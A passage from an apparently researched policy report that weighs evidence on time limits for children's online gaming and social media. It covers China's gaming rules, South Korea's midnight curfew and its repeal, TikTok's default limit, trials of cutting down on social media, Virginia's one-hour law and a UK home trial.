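Renting an account is a rarer route than borrowing one within the family, perhaps because it costs money and means trusting a stranger. Since January 2024, national regulations on protecting minors online have forbidden online services to rent or sell game accounts to minors. Before the ban, *20款手游未成年人保护机制测评（2022）* (2022), a test of 20 mobile games by a research institute at the Nanfang Finance media group (南方财经全媒体集团合规科技研究院), found slightly less scope for renting and buying accounts than before, but minors could still get into many of the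 games that way. In 2024 the institute gave the 20 games it tested an average of 79.1 points for child protection, up 3.5 on the year before, according to 环球网's *机构发布24年手游防沉迷测评* (2024). These scores rate the companies' safeguards and don't measure how many children get past them.

The government and the video platforms also began extending limits beyond games. In September 2021 Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, put users it had verified as under 14 into a youth mode that limited them to 40 minutes a day and locked them out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Other platforms offered similar modes, which usually restrict content and spending as well as time. 方, 吴 and 杨 (2026), of Beijing Normal University, describe how this "minor mode" grew from something platforms tried on their own into a legal requirement.

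In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued draft guidelines that would have extended minor mode to the whole device by linking phones, app stores and apps. The default limits would have been an hour a day for children aged 8 to 15 and two hours for those aged 16 and 17, and a child could have left the mode only with a parent's confirmation. A device-wide limit like this would address the main weakness of the gaming rule, because children could not gain extra time by switching from games to video.

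Few children seem to want youth mode, though. In the county survey, 42% had ever used one, and about as many said it had too many restrictions. Pupils complained that the videos were childish, that search did not work and that 40 minutes was too short. An adult usually has to switch the mode on, so the children with the least supervision are the least likely to have it. 方 and colleagues also criticise the content, the technical safeguards and the way companies, families and government work together.

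### What a limit on games alone achieved

In November 2022 China's main games industry association declared that underage gaming addiction had been "basically resolved", according to The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022). The association's games committee and the research firm Gamma Data survey minors and parents. In 游戏工委、伽马数据's *2024中国游戏产业未成年人保护报告* (2024), 75.1% of minors played for three hours a week or less, almost exactly the 2022 level. In 2025 the share was 71%, according to 半月谈's *游戏防沉迷进入“家庭攻坚”阶段* (2025), an article from a state-run magazine. So after four years of the strict rule, more than a quarter of minors in the industry's own survey still played for longer than an ordinary week allows, though some of that play may have been in offline games or holiday weeks. In the county survey, 43% of pupils played for more than three hours a day at weekends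 and in holidays.

Official surveys by the Communist Youth League and the China Internet Network Information Center measure how many minors play, not for how long. The share who played mobile games was 53.2% in 2021 (Yang and colleagues) and 62.8% in 2022 (Wang). The rule seems to have done little to reduce the number of players, which is not surprising because a cap limits playing time.

Short video has caught up with games. In the 2022 official survey, 54.1% of minors who used the internet often watched short videos, according to Global Times' *China has 193 million underage netizens* (2023). 方 and colleagues give more recent figures of 70.3% for short video and 65.6% for games, although differences in wording may account for part of the rise. They also report that 25.3% of minors interact with AI or virtual assistants, an activity the gaming limits do not cover.

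张, 李 and 汪 (2026) surveyed 1,066 secondary pupils for *青少年问题性网络使用调研报告*. They judged the risk of gaming addiction to be relatively contained, but classed 77.7% of the pupils as at high risk of problematic phone use. That label looks too broad, because the same pupils reported an average of only 33 minutes of online entertainment on a school day. Still, the finding that the risk is higher for phone use in general than for gaming fits the other evidence.

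According to the industry report, games took up less than 20% of the time minors spent on online entertainment by 2025. The gaming rule may have contributed, but short video was also gaining popularity among adults, whom the rule does not cover. At that share, even a gaming limit that every child obeyed would leave more than 80% of their online entertainment time unchanged.

The limits probably reduced gaming among children who had no adult's identity to use, but they may have left children who borrowed one less protected. A ten-year-old playing on a grandmother's account also avoids the spending caps and other safeguards for minors, because the account is registered to an adult.

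## South Korea's midnight gaming curfew

From 20 November 2011 until the end of 2021, South Korea barred companies from offering online games to anyone under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. The rule, which Koreans called the shutdown system or the Cinderella law, did not limit how long children could play during the rest of the day. The largest evaluation found that it cut internet use by less than four minutes a day at first, and by no measurable amount after two years.

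### The law and its gaps

Legislators first proposed a curfew in 2005 but passed one only after lowering the age limit from 19 to 16, according to *Status and Problems of Online Game Regulations for Juvenile Protection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2015). A 2011 government survey classed 22.4% of 10-to-19-year-olds as addicted to the internet or at risk of it. Several deaths, including those of gamers who had played without rest, had also alarmed the public (*Assembly passes online game curfew bill for youth*, The Korea Times, 2011). The law aimed to prevent addiction and protect children's sleep.

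Games companies had to check the real name and age of anyone who signed up, and needed a parent's consent for under-16s. At midnight they had to end the sessions of players registered as under 16. A company that failed to do so risked a fine of up to 10 million won (roughly $9,000 at the time), and the people responsible risked up to two years in prison. As in China, the check did not establish whether the person playing was the account's owner.

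The law defined online games as those provided "in real time" over a network. Read literally, this definition includes mobile games, but the government exempted them. Sang, Park and Seo (2016), in *Mobile Game Regulation in South Korea*, report that the government considered extending the curfew to them. They were still exempt when it decided to end the curfew in 2021, and by then many children played mainly mobile games.

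### What the evaluations found

The best evidence comes from a large national survey of teenagers. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use*, applied difference-in-differences to the survey's 2011 to 2015 data, comparing 142,329 teenagers aged 15 or below with 101,628 aged 16 or above, whom the curfew did not cover. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's estimates and p-values.

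| Year | Change in under-16s' daily internet use, relative to older teenagers | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | −3.6 minutes | −5.8 to −1.5 |
| 2013 | −3.2 minutes | −5.7 to −0.7 |
| 2014 | −1.1 minutes | −3.7 to +1.4 |
| 2015 | +2.2 minutes | −0.5 to +4.9 |

The curfew did not change sleeping hours or internet addiction, and Choi and colleagues call its effect on internet use "practically insignificant". Yang and colleagues, who surveyed rural children in China, cite Choi's study as showing that internet use fell only in the first two years. That is roughly right, but it makes the early drop sound larger than it was. It is also less certain that the effect faded than that it was small, because the ranges for 2013 and 2014 overlap heavily.

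This finding of almost no effect deserves more weight than the similar findings from China, because the sample was big enough to detect a change of three minutes. Still, the data include at most one survey from before the curfew, so they can't show whether internet use in the two age groups had been following the same trend. Smartphones were also spreading fast. If younger teenagers got their first phones later than older ones, their internet use would have been catching up between 2012 and 2015, which could have hidden a lasting effect.

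The early fall was larger and lasted longer among girls. This is hard to reconcile with a curfew on games, which took up a much smaller share of leisure for women and girls (17%) than for men and boys (44%) in a survey that Kim and colleagues cite. Girls may have followed the rule more readily, and the fall may also have had some other cause.

*Protecting Consumers from Themselves* (Jo, Sunder and colleagues, 2020) used records of individual players' game time and spending. It combined difference-in-differences with regression discontinuity, which compares people just either side of a cutoff such as an age limit, and propensity score matching, which pairs people who looked alike beforehand. Overall play fell, but less among heavy players than among average ones. The estimate changed sign for the heaviest players, so if anything they played more.

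Borrowed accounts can't easily explain that last result, because a boy who switched to his father's account would have had less play recorded on his own account. The heaviest players more likely made up the lost hours in the afternoon and evening, when the law allowed them to play. The fall in average play fits with the tiny change in internet use, because a child who stops gaming at midnight can still watch videos online.

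A Korean-language study, *게임 셧다운(shutdown)제 정책이 청소년의 게임사용시간에 미치는 효과 연구* (2014), found no effect on young people's game time from either the curfew or a separate voluntary system that let parents or players ask companies to set limits. The finding on the voluntary system became more important when the government later ended the curfew and kept only that system.

### Why a midnight curfew changed so little

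The curfew may have done little because few under-16s played after midnight, or because children switched to games it did not cover or played under a parent's identity. All three probably played a part, but the small number of night-time players seems to matter most for the averages.

In a 2011 survey by the Korea Creative Content Agency, 10.2% of 9-to-14-year-olds and 18.0% of 15-to-19-year-olds played between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents mostly play late at night, but these figures suggest that most do not. The survey's hours started two hours before the curfew, so the share playing after midnight was probably lower, unless the survey asked only about children's main playing time.

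If a tenth of under-16s had played during the curfew hours and the law had cut each one's internet use by an hour, average use would have fallen by only six minutes a day. The actual fall in 2012 was 3.6 minutes, which would be about 36 minutes for each night-time player if a tenth of under-16s played at night. That is a real change for those children, but even if all of that time had gone to sleep, the average teenager would have slept less than four minutes longer.

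The curfew was even less likely to reduce total play. A 2017 survey of 3,217 pupils in grades 4 to 9, used in *Adolescent Internet gaming addiction and personality characteristics by game genre*, found that they played for an average of 42 minutes on weekdays and 74 minutes at weekends. Most children could fit that in well before midnight. A curfew that starts at 10 p.m., as in China's 2019 rule, or at 9 p.m., as in a trial in British homes, covers more of the hours when children are awake.

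Games also may not have been the main reason teenagers stayed up. Hwang Seong-gi, a law professor at Hanyang University, argued in Asia Economy that Korean adolescents lose sleep because of the college entrance system and private tuition, and that the law mistakenly treated games as the cause. Hwang opposed the curfew on principle and did not test this claim, but the lack of any change in sleep is consistent with it.

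The move to phones explains the curfew's small effect in later years better than in the first. In the 2011 survey, 67.1% of respondents named online games as their favourite kind and 15.3% named mobile games, though the mobile share had almost doubled in a year. Most players were therefore still using games the curfew covered when it began, yet internet use hardly fell. By 2021 many children were playing on phones, where the curfew did not apply. There is less evidence that players moved to foreign games. Microsoft seems not to have applied the curfew to Minecraft, which is popular with teenagers, until 2021.

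Children certainly borrowed identities, but none of these studies measured how many. Just over a month after the law took effect, TechSpot reported that a panel commissioned by the games site This Is Game considered its impact "nominal" because young players were finding workarounds. Without a figure like the 14% to 77% from China, the extent to which borrowed identities explain the curfew's weak effect is unknown.

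Borrowed identities had already undermined a curfew in Thailand. From July 2003 the Thai government asked companies to keep under-18s off online games between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Adults who wanted to play later had to take an identity card and a photo to a post office, which passed their details to the companies. Kim and colleagues write that the system existed in name only, because companies struggled to verify users and adolescents could easily use other people's identification. Thailand then switched to keeping adolescents out of internet cafés after 10 p.m. In Vietnam, Hanoi ordered internet cafés to block games between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. from March 2011, apparently for customers of any age, which would avoid the need to check identities. It also cut off 204 cafés within 200 metres of schools. Kim and colleagues report no results for the Hanoi curfew, but only 7.9% of the 370,390 students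 in a Vietnamese government survey said they played after 10 p.m., so there too a night-time block could have affected only a small minority.

### Repeal and the limits that parents choose

A civic group and the games industry's association challenged the curfew in the Constitutional Court. Under Korean law, a restriction on basic rights must have a legitimate purpose, use suitable means, restrict people no more than necessary, and be proportionate to the public benefit. The Court upheld the curfew in 2014.

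South Korea abolished the law seven years later, after a dispute over Minecraft. In 2021, while merging the game's accounts into its own system, Microsoft decided to apply the curfew to under-16s, according to Han, in *Ministry of Gender Equality and Family "Supporting National Assembly Discussion*. Politicians from both main parties had proposed abolishing the curfew, and another bill would have let parents exempt their children. The debate had also moved from the interests of the games industry to teenagers' self-determination and parents' right to set their own rules. Two ministries reversed their position after this shift, according to Korea Economic Institute's *Arguments for Individual Choice Gains Traction*.

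On 25 August 2021 the government announced that it would end the curfew. The ministries said the curfew had become less effective because many children now played mobile games, which it did not cover, and mainly used the internet for videos and social media. They added that the state had limited play unilaterally, which could infringe children's right to decide for themselves (Bahk, 2021, *Korea to lift game curfew for children*). The industry association said the curfew had "choked" the games industry. Jo and colleagues found a negligible effect on revenue, so any harm must have come from other things, such as the cost of compliance. The National Assembly passed the repeal on 11 November 2021, according to Ungovr's *South Korea*, a compilation of national laws, and the curfew ended on 1 January 2022.

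The government presented the "game time selection system", which had existed since 2012, as the curfew's replacement. Under-18s or their parents can require a games company to block play at times they choose. Unlike a default limit, the block applies only if someone requests it. It also works game by game, so a child blocked from one game can still play another.

The only published uptake figures come from the Culture Ministry. The share of players using the system ranged from 1% to 28% across 40 games from seven companies, according to Niche Gamer's *South Korea Ends Midnight Gaming Curfew for Under 16s*. These figures date from the curfew period, when parents of under-16s may have seen less need to ask for limits of their own. Even so, nearly three-quarters of players had no chosen limit in the game with the highest uptake. The government tried to widen access by having the Game Culture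 Foundation, a body under the ministry, handle applications, and by letting teachers and social workers apply for children without parents.

Some compulsory duties remain. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's English version of the Youth Protection Act no longer includes the curfew article, but it keeps the articles on parental consent and on notifying parents. Open Net Korea's *Minors’ Digital Rights Trapped in State Paternalism* criticises a court decision that kept identity checks for games because the court found that excessive gaming among minors was still a social problem.

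In July 2026 the Korea Media and Communications Commission floated a plan to stop children under 14 from opening social media accounts. Its chairman, Kim Jong-cheol, cited the shutdown law as a reason to proceed carefully, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's media watchdog floats possible social media ban for children under 14* (2026). Jung (2026) reports in *Gov't weighs tighter social media restrictions for minors, targeting addictive features* that, as of November, the commission was also considering turning off personalised recommendations and infinite scrolling by default for 14-to-19-year-olds, and letting younger children use social media with a parent's consent. Park Kyung-sin, a law professor at Korea University, compared the plan to the gaming curfew and called instead for treating teenagers who struggle with addiction or for filtering harmful content.

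The parents Bahk (2026) interviewed for *Korean parents welcome gov't move to curb minors' social media use* mostly liked the idea of limits but doubted they would work. One mother expected children to use their parents' accounts. Another worried more about AI character apps than about Instagram, because it is very hard for parents to pull a child away once the child is absorbed in one.

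## Time limits built into phones and apps

Outside East Asia, most time limits that teenagers encounter come from app companies and phone makers. The limits differ mainly in who can switch them off. A teenager can close a reminder with a tap and override a default limit by entering a code, but needs a parent to lift a limit that the parent controls. When TikTok tested its 60-minute default limit, teenagers' average use fell by about a minute and a half a day. Trials in which young adults tried to cut down have had mixed results, and in the most recent trials most people went over their limit.

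### Reminders, defaults and parental locks

Reminders are the weakest kind of limit. Meta launched Instagram's teen accounts in September 2024 with a notice that tells teenagers to leave the app after 60 minutes in a day, but they can close the notice and keep using the app. TikTok shows videos that encourage people to take a break, which a TikTok executive internally called "useful" talking points but "not altogether effective", according to KSL's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, an Associated Press report on a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky.

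TikTok's 60-minute daily limit for teenagers, introduced in March 2023, is a default that a passcode overrides. Teenagers can also raise the limit to two hours or switch it off, as the Hawaii Attorney General (2025) points out in a lawsuit against TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance. Defaults tend to work well for settings that people rarely think about, but a daily time limit makes teenagers reconsider the setting every day, when they most want to keep watching.

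Parents can impose a firmer limit. TikTok's Family Pairing tool lets parents link their account to a teenager's and set a daily limit of between 40 minutes and two hours, according to Michigan Public's *Inside the TikTok documents* (2024). Parents can also pause a teenager's access, a TikTok spokesperson told Fortune (2025). Apple's Screen Time and Google's Family Link work on the phone itself. A parent sets a daily allowance for an app or the whole device, and the child has to ask for more. A child can get round a limit on the phone by using a friend's phone, but not by opening a second TikTok account.

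These locks work only if parents turn them on. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Released Excerpts from Internal TikTok Documents* lists Family Pairing among the features that TikTok knew were easy to get round or not widely used, but considered a good talking point with policymakers. The excerpts give no figures for its use. Blocks on games in South Korea were also voluntary, and only a minority of players had one, even in the game with the highest uptake. Parents also have to know which apps need a limit, and many parents in the Australian survey did not know that their child had used a companion app.

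### What TikTok's own test found

The figures for TikTok's default time limit come from internal documents that several US states obtained while investigating the company. Kentucky's attorney general accidentally revealed some of them in October 2024 by filing a complaint with faulty redactions. KSL and Michigan Public report from that complaint that teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day in TikTok's experiment with the time-limit prompt. The Hawaii Attorney General's complaint dates the experiment to March 2023 and also describes the effect as almost nil, though the public version redacts the minutes.

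Average use fell by about 1.4%. If every teenager had stopped at the hour, the average would have been at most 60 minutes, a fall of at least 48.5 minutes. The actual fall was about 3% of that, roughly what would have happened if one teenager in 30 had stopped at the hour and the rest had typed in the passcode.

TikTok spokesperson Alex Haurek said that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and relies on outdated documents. The documents are old, and the states chose which passages to quote. The study dates from the month the limit came out, so the effect may have changed since. But the figure comes from the company's own experiment, and Haurek did not offer a different one in statements to the two outlets.

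Kentucky alleges that TikTok never meant the limit to cut use by much. According to KSL, TikTok judged the limit's success by three measures, none of which was whether teenagers spent less time on the app. The first was whether press coverage made people trust TikTok more. TikTok allegedly planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers cut their use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. A TikTok manager wrote in an internal document, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent."

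According to the Hawaii Attorney General's complaint, when people delete their accounts and give "I'm on TikTok too much" as the reason, the app also reminds them that they could set a time limit instead. The complaint quotes an internal admission that minors lack the "executive function to control their screen time", which is a good reason not to let them override their own limit. New Jersey's complaint (2024) notes that ByteDance does impose a daily limit on some young users of Douyin.

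A daily limit may not do much about late-night use. TikTok stopped sending notifications during certain night hours, but almost 20% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 and 17 were still active between midnight and 5 a.m., according to the Hawaii Attorney General. It is unclear whether TikTok counted users over a single night or a longer period. If the figures reflect a typical night, a curfew on TikTok would affect a larger share of teenagers than South Korea's curfew on games did.

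### Trials of cutting down

TikTok measured only minutes of use, so evidence on mood and sleep has to come from other sources. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to cut down or carry on as usual, so the groups should be alike at the start and any later difference should come from the instruction to cut down. Most recent studies have recruited young adults, not minors.

*Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes the newest results, from four experiments published in *Clinical Psychological Science*. The researchers asked young adults to keep their social media use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. More than 870 people took part, some of them university students. The vast majority of those with a cap exceeded it, and their mental health did not improve.

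This does not show that using social media less has no benefit, because the experiments tested the effect of asking people to cut down. Suppose that keeping to a cap eases depression by a quarter of a standard deviation, and that one person in five keeps to it. If the others don't change, the average benefit across everyone with a cap is only a twentieth of a standard deviation. Researchers would need more than 12,000 participants to detect that reliably. They could look only at the people who kept to the cap, but those people may have more self-control or may be having an easier month, so the comparison would no longer be fair. (Someone who goes from three hours to 90 minutes has also broken a 60-minute cap, so there may have been more cutting down than the failure rate suggests.)

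For a government or company considering a limit with no lock, the effect of asking people to limit their use is still what matters. In both the experiments and TikTok's test, most people went past a limit they could ignore.

Earlier trials were more encouraging. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials of cutting down on social media or giving it up, with 1,491 participants in total. Depression symptoms fell by 0.25 standard deviations after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. With an effect that size, the average person who cut down would have fewer symptoms than about 60% of those who carried on. The margin of error runs from 0.10, an effect few people would notice, to 0.41, a worthwhile improvement.

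The four new experiments have more than half as many participants as those ten trials together. If their true average effect was close to zero, adding them would cut the combined estimate by about a third, to roughly 0.16. Asking young adults to cut down therefore probably has a small average benefit, perhaps 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations.

Many trials are also too small to be conclusive alone. In *Causal effects of social media use*, Maerevoet, Van de Casteele and colleagues (2025) studied self-esteem, sleep and emotional wellbeing in people aged 21 on average. After two weeks of ordinary use, 35 participants were limited to 30 minutes a day while 32 carried on as before. Comparing two groups of that size only at the end would give researchers about a one-in-six chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. Measuring everyone beforehand, as this team did, improves the odds,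 but not enough to make one such trial decisive.

The small average may hide a larger benefit for some people. May and colleagues estimate that 47% of the variation between trials reflected real differences in the effect rather than chance. Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026) reports on a population-based JAMA Pediatrics study suggesting that heavy users who already have symptoms of depression or anxiety may benefit from cutting down. The Hawaii Attorney General cites a 2018 experiment in which college students with high depression scores improved when limited to 30 minutes a day, compared with students who kept their usual habits. If this pattern holds for teenagers, a cap on everyone would mostly restrict people who gain little from it.

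### Limits people choose and limits others impose

The largest improvements were among people who chose to stop using social media. In *Social media detox and youth mental health*, researchers tracked 373 people aged 18 to 24 for two weeks, then offered them a week off Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and X, which 295 accepted. AAFP's *Smartphones, Social Media, and Adolescent Health Outcomes* reports that among those who accepted, anxiety symptoms fell by 16.1%, depression symptoms by 24.8% and insomnia by 14.5%.

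The study of a one-week social media break had no randomized control group, so several psychologists told reporters that it was of limited value, according to The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025). People who accept a break may already suspect that social media is making them miserable, and they may expect to feel better without it. Some will also have been going through a bad fortnight when the study began and would have recovered anyway. The break did not necessarily reduce total screen time, as Sanganeria notes in *Breaks from social media can improve youth mental health, study finds*. Some participants evidently switched to other things on their phones, so less time on screens can't fully explain the improvement.

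Limits that people choose show, at best, how cutting down affects those who want to do it. Imposed limits also cover teenagers who don't want them, so their effects include responses such as borrowing an account or resenting the rule. Randomised trials have features of both, because chance decides who gets the limit but everyone has volunteered for the study. That willingness alone probably makes trials overstate how much a law would improve wellbeing, but a law can lock people out, which a researcher's instruction can't. China's gaming rule did cut play among high school students, but their reported wellbeing fell slightly if it changed at all.

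Trials of individuals also miss the effect of everyone stopping together, as *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) argues in detail. A girl who quits Instagram by herself may miss out on her friends' plans, but if her whole class quits, her friends have to make plans elsewhere. Social media may have changed teenage life even for those who don't use it, and a trial that takes a few people off it for a few weeks can't detect that. Most trials also measure the effect of quitting after years of use, while many policies aim to stop children from starting. The paper still recommends individual trials as evidence for a person deciding whether to quit, or a parent deciding whether to let a child join. For public policy, it favours trials that randomly assign whole groups.

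Several teams have planned trials of that kind. Under the protocol for *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity*, researchers use an online tool to randomly assign whole groups of friends, and ask those in the reduction arm to use their phones for at most an hour a day for four weeks. Participants may not use social media on computers or tablets during that time, which rules out switching devices to get round the limit. *NOMO app and teenage social media use* compares British schools with and without an app that rewards 13-to-15-year-olds for spending less time on their phones. *The IRL Trial* (2026), also based in schools, had not begun recruiting when it was registered in July. The British government has already tried imposing limits on 13-to-17-year-olds at home, but DSIT's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) describes a month-long interview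 study, not a trial of the limits' average effect.

### Virginia's one-hour default

Virginia tried to combine a default limit with a parental lock. SB 854, which its legislature passed unanimously, requires social media platforms to limit under-16s to an hour a day on each service from 1 January 2026. A parent can raise or lower the limit by giving verifiable consent. Companies that don't correct a violation within 30 days of a warning face penalties of up to $7,500 per violation.

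This design is stronger than TikTok's because the teenager can't lift the limit alone and the limit applies even if the parent does nothing. TikTok's minute and a half is therefore weak evidence of what Virginia's law would achieve. But the law counts each service separately, so a 15-year-old could spend an hour on each of four apps. It also lets platforms establish age with a "neutral age screen", which in practice usually means asking for a date of birth. And it covers only services on which users connect with one another, so it wouldn't cover an app in which each user talks only to a chatbot.

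NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, YouTube and Reddit, sued before the law took effect. On 27 February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia barred the state from enforcing the law against NetChoice's members while the case continues (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2026). Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles accepted that Virginia has a compelling interest in protecting children, but found that the law probably violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

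Much of the ruling is based on the law's exemptions. The limit does not apply to services that mainly offer news, sport, entertainment, online shopping or material the provider selected itself. Giles concluded that the law therefore restricts speech by subject, which triggers strict scrutiny in American law. Under that test, the state must use the least restrictive way of reaching its goal. One of NetChoice's examples was a church service longer than an hour. A 15-year-old would need a parent's consent to finish watching it on YouTube, but not to watch a similar programme on a streaming service. Adults would also have to show their age to use the platforms freely.

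Virginia argued that it was only helping parents, and its appeal brief calls the measure a "Parental Control Provision" (Virginia, 2026). Giles said the state may enforce a ban that a parent has set but may not set one that the parent has to undo. Virginia also argued that existing parental controls had failed because parents did not use them. Giles replied that the state could work with companies and advertise the tools, and that the legal question was whether a less restrictive option existed, not whether the law would work.

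The state's factual point is strong, since evidence from TikTok and South Korea suggests that many parents leave such tools off. No one has shown that advertising would change that. Under this ruling, a limit that parents must switch on themselves has the clearest legal footing, but it probably also reaches the fewest children. A law without exemptions by subject might fare better, but Giles found that this law would probably fail even the more lenient test that courts apply to rules that ignore the content of speech.

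Virginia appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The court declined to let the state enforce the law during the appeal, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Reinstate Time Limits For Social Media*. It declined again on 24 August 2026, by two votes to one, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026). At the hearing on 28 October, one judge said the law had a "big brother atmosphere" and suggested that he would uphold the block on enforcement, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*. Because the litigation has kept the limit from being enforced on the largest platforms, it has produced no data on how teenagers would respond.

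Other appeals courts have been more willing to allow state limits on minors' social media use. The Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio in June 2026, in a decision that Masnick and Gellis (2026) attack on Techdirt as a moral panic. In October the Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge to Georgia's restrictions on under-16s, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026), and allowed Florida to enforce its own law, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*. These laws restrict access rather than limit time, so the rulings don't settle Virginia's case. They leave open the odd possibility that some states may keep younger teenagers off social media while Virginia may not limit them to an hour a day.

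## The UK trial of a daily limit, a curfew and app removal

In May 2026 the British government had parents try three limits on teenagers' social media at home: a usage cap, a curfew, and removal of the apps, which stood in for an access ban. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) covers 309 families. They found the curfew easiest to live with and gave the clearest accounts of better sleep under it. Removing the apps seemed to help concentration most, but it also cut teenagers off from their friends. Families most often broke or changed the cap. The government announced a ban for under-16s on 15 June, while Savanta was still interviewing.

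### How the trial worked

Savanta ran the trial for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Savanta found families with a child aged 13 to 17 through a recruitment agency, interviewed parent and teenager separately in April, and interviewed 307 of the 309 families again in June. From 2 to 31 May, 76 families limited each app to 15 minutes a day, 81 blocked the apps from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., 74 deleted them and blocked reinstallation, and a control group of 78 changed nothing. Parents set the limits with the phone's own controls, such as Apple's Screen Time and Google's Family Link. On iPhones, they also used a passcode that only the parent was supposed to know.

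The limits applied to Snapchat, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and Reddit, but not to WhatsApp, iMessage, YouTube, Google Classroom or Teams. Families could add other social apps, such as Discord or Twitch, to the restricted list.

The cap applied to each app separately, so a teenager who used all six could spend 90 minutes a day on them. One who used only Snapchat, TikTok and Instagram, the three most prominent apps in the interviews, had 45 minutes. Both are far below the average of 4.3 hours a day that teenagers in England and Wales report spending on social media, according to the Youth Endowment Fund's *Children, violence and vulnerability* (2026), a survey of nearly 10,000 13-to-17-year-olds. That figure may include YouTube, which the trial did not restrict. Some parents misread the instructions and allowed 15 minutes for all the apps together.

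In March, the UK government's *Children and parents to pilot social media bans, time limits and curfews* promised a cap of one hour a day and a six-week trial. Savanta doesn't explain why the cap became 15 minutes per app or why the trial was cut to one month. Most caps that companies or legislators have proposed, including TikTok's default and Virginia's law, are closer to an hour. The trial can therefore show how families cope with a very tight cap, but it provides little evidence on whether they would have kept to a looser one.

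### Who kept to the limits

Savanta sorted the families into three levels of compliance after the second interviews.

| Group | Kept to the limit fully | Mostly, with small changes | Did not keep to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap: 15 minutes per app (75 families) | 32 (43%) | 28 (37%) | 15 (20%) |
| Curfew: 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. (81) | 53 (65%) | 23 (28%) | 5 (6%) |
| Apps removed (73) | 51 (70%) | 19 (26%) | 3 (4%) |

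The daily limit did worse than the curfew and app removal, by a margin too wide to attribute to chance. The difference between the other two was too small to be meaningful.

The 15-minute cap was hard to keep because it came up again every day, often several times. It cut teenagers off in the middle of a conversation or a revision video, and they asked their parents for more time. One parent described a stream of pleading messages. Some parents who gave in for an evening forgot to put the limit back. Many families raised the allowance, exempted an app or added an evening curfew. Even parents who already limited social media found 15 minutes a big step down, because they had typically allowed between half an hour and two hours.

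The curfew needed far less attention once a parent had set it up, because the phone applied it automatically. It also matched what many families already did at bedtime. Some parents mistakenly locked the whole phone, including alarms and homework tools, but they could usually fix that. Removing the apps took more determination at first, but families bargained less afterwards because there was no allowance to argue over.

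These figures probably make all three limits look better than they are, especially removal, because families had a say in which limit they got. Savanta gives two accounts of the allocation that are hard to reconcile. In one, families signed up without knowing which group they would join. In the other, recruiters explained all four groups and placed each family in the one it felt most comfortable with. Either way, preference played a large part, and some families who felt unable to follow their limit switched to another.

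Savanta notes that some families assigned to app removal had already moved out of that group because they thought they couldn't enforce it, and that most of the parents who remained were already using parental controls. It does not give the number who moved. If ten families moved and none would have fully complied, full compliance with removal would have been 61% instead of 70%. A law that removed apps from every teenager's phone would also apply to families like these.

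The compliance figures also depend on what families told the interviewers. Savanta did not monitor phones, for ethical and practical reasons, so a child who used an old handset all month would count as fully compliant if neither the child nor the parents mentioned it. Families who abandoned their limit altogether lost a £20 bonus, which gave them a small incentive to report partial compliance instead.

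Two features of the trial made compliance easier. Teenagers knew the limit would end after a month, and several said this helped them put up with it. Parents could also blame the study, which made arguments at home somewhat less heated. Parents could blame a permanent law in the same way, but teenagers would have no end date.

### Workarounds and other screens

Teenagers most often got around all three limits by using another device, such as a tablet, laptop, games console or old phone. Some opened the apps in a browser. In the removal group, where the main phone was hardest to unlock, some parents confiscated spare devices, moved laptops into shared rooms and changed passcodes. Savanta describes a cycle in some of these homes, with parents adding restrictions and teenagers finding ways around them. Several parents doubted that ordinary families could keep enforcing the limits without help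 from the platforms.

The British trial limited only the phone, whereas China's limit applied to the account, and children mostly needed an adult's identity to get around it. The workarounds in the British trial are therefore a poor guide to those children would use under a national ban on accounts.

Teenagers in the cap and removal groups largely spent the time they saved from social media on YouTube, television, Netflix and games, so their total screen time often stayed about the same. One parent in the removal group had expected less time on the phone, but "it just transferred to other places". The shift to YouTube was probably larger because the trial did not restrict it. Some participants pointed out that its short-video feed, Shorts, works just like TikTok.

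Teenagers under the curfew made up much of the lost time on the same apps, using them more heavily before 9 p.m. and checking them again as soon as the block lifted in the morning. Daytime use hardly changed, and some kept talking to friends at night through games consoles.

Teenagers in all three groups also described spending more time offline, including reading, drawing, exercising, revising or being with their families. Those who already had a sports club or a hobby found this easiest, while those with long empty afternoons tended to pick up another device. Because the trial did not measure use, it is unclear how much of the lost time went to offline activities and how much to other screens.

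### Sleep, concentration and mood

The curfew group reported better sleep most consistently. Teenagers said they went to bed earlier, fell asleep faster and felt less tired the next day. Control families also described late-night scrolling and tired mornings, but rarely changed anything. Sleep improved for only some of the cap group, partly because teenagers replaced TikTok in the evening with television or games. The removal group often slept better too, though the gain was smaller where parents already took phones away at night.

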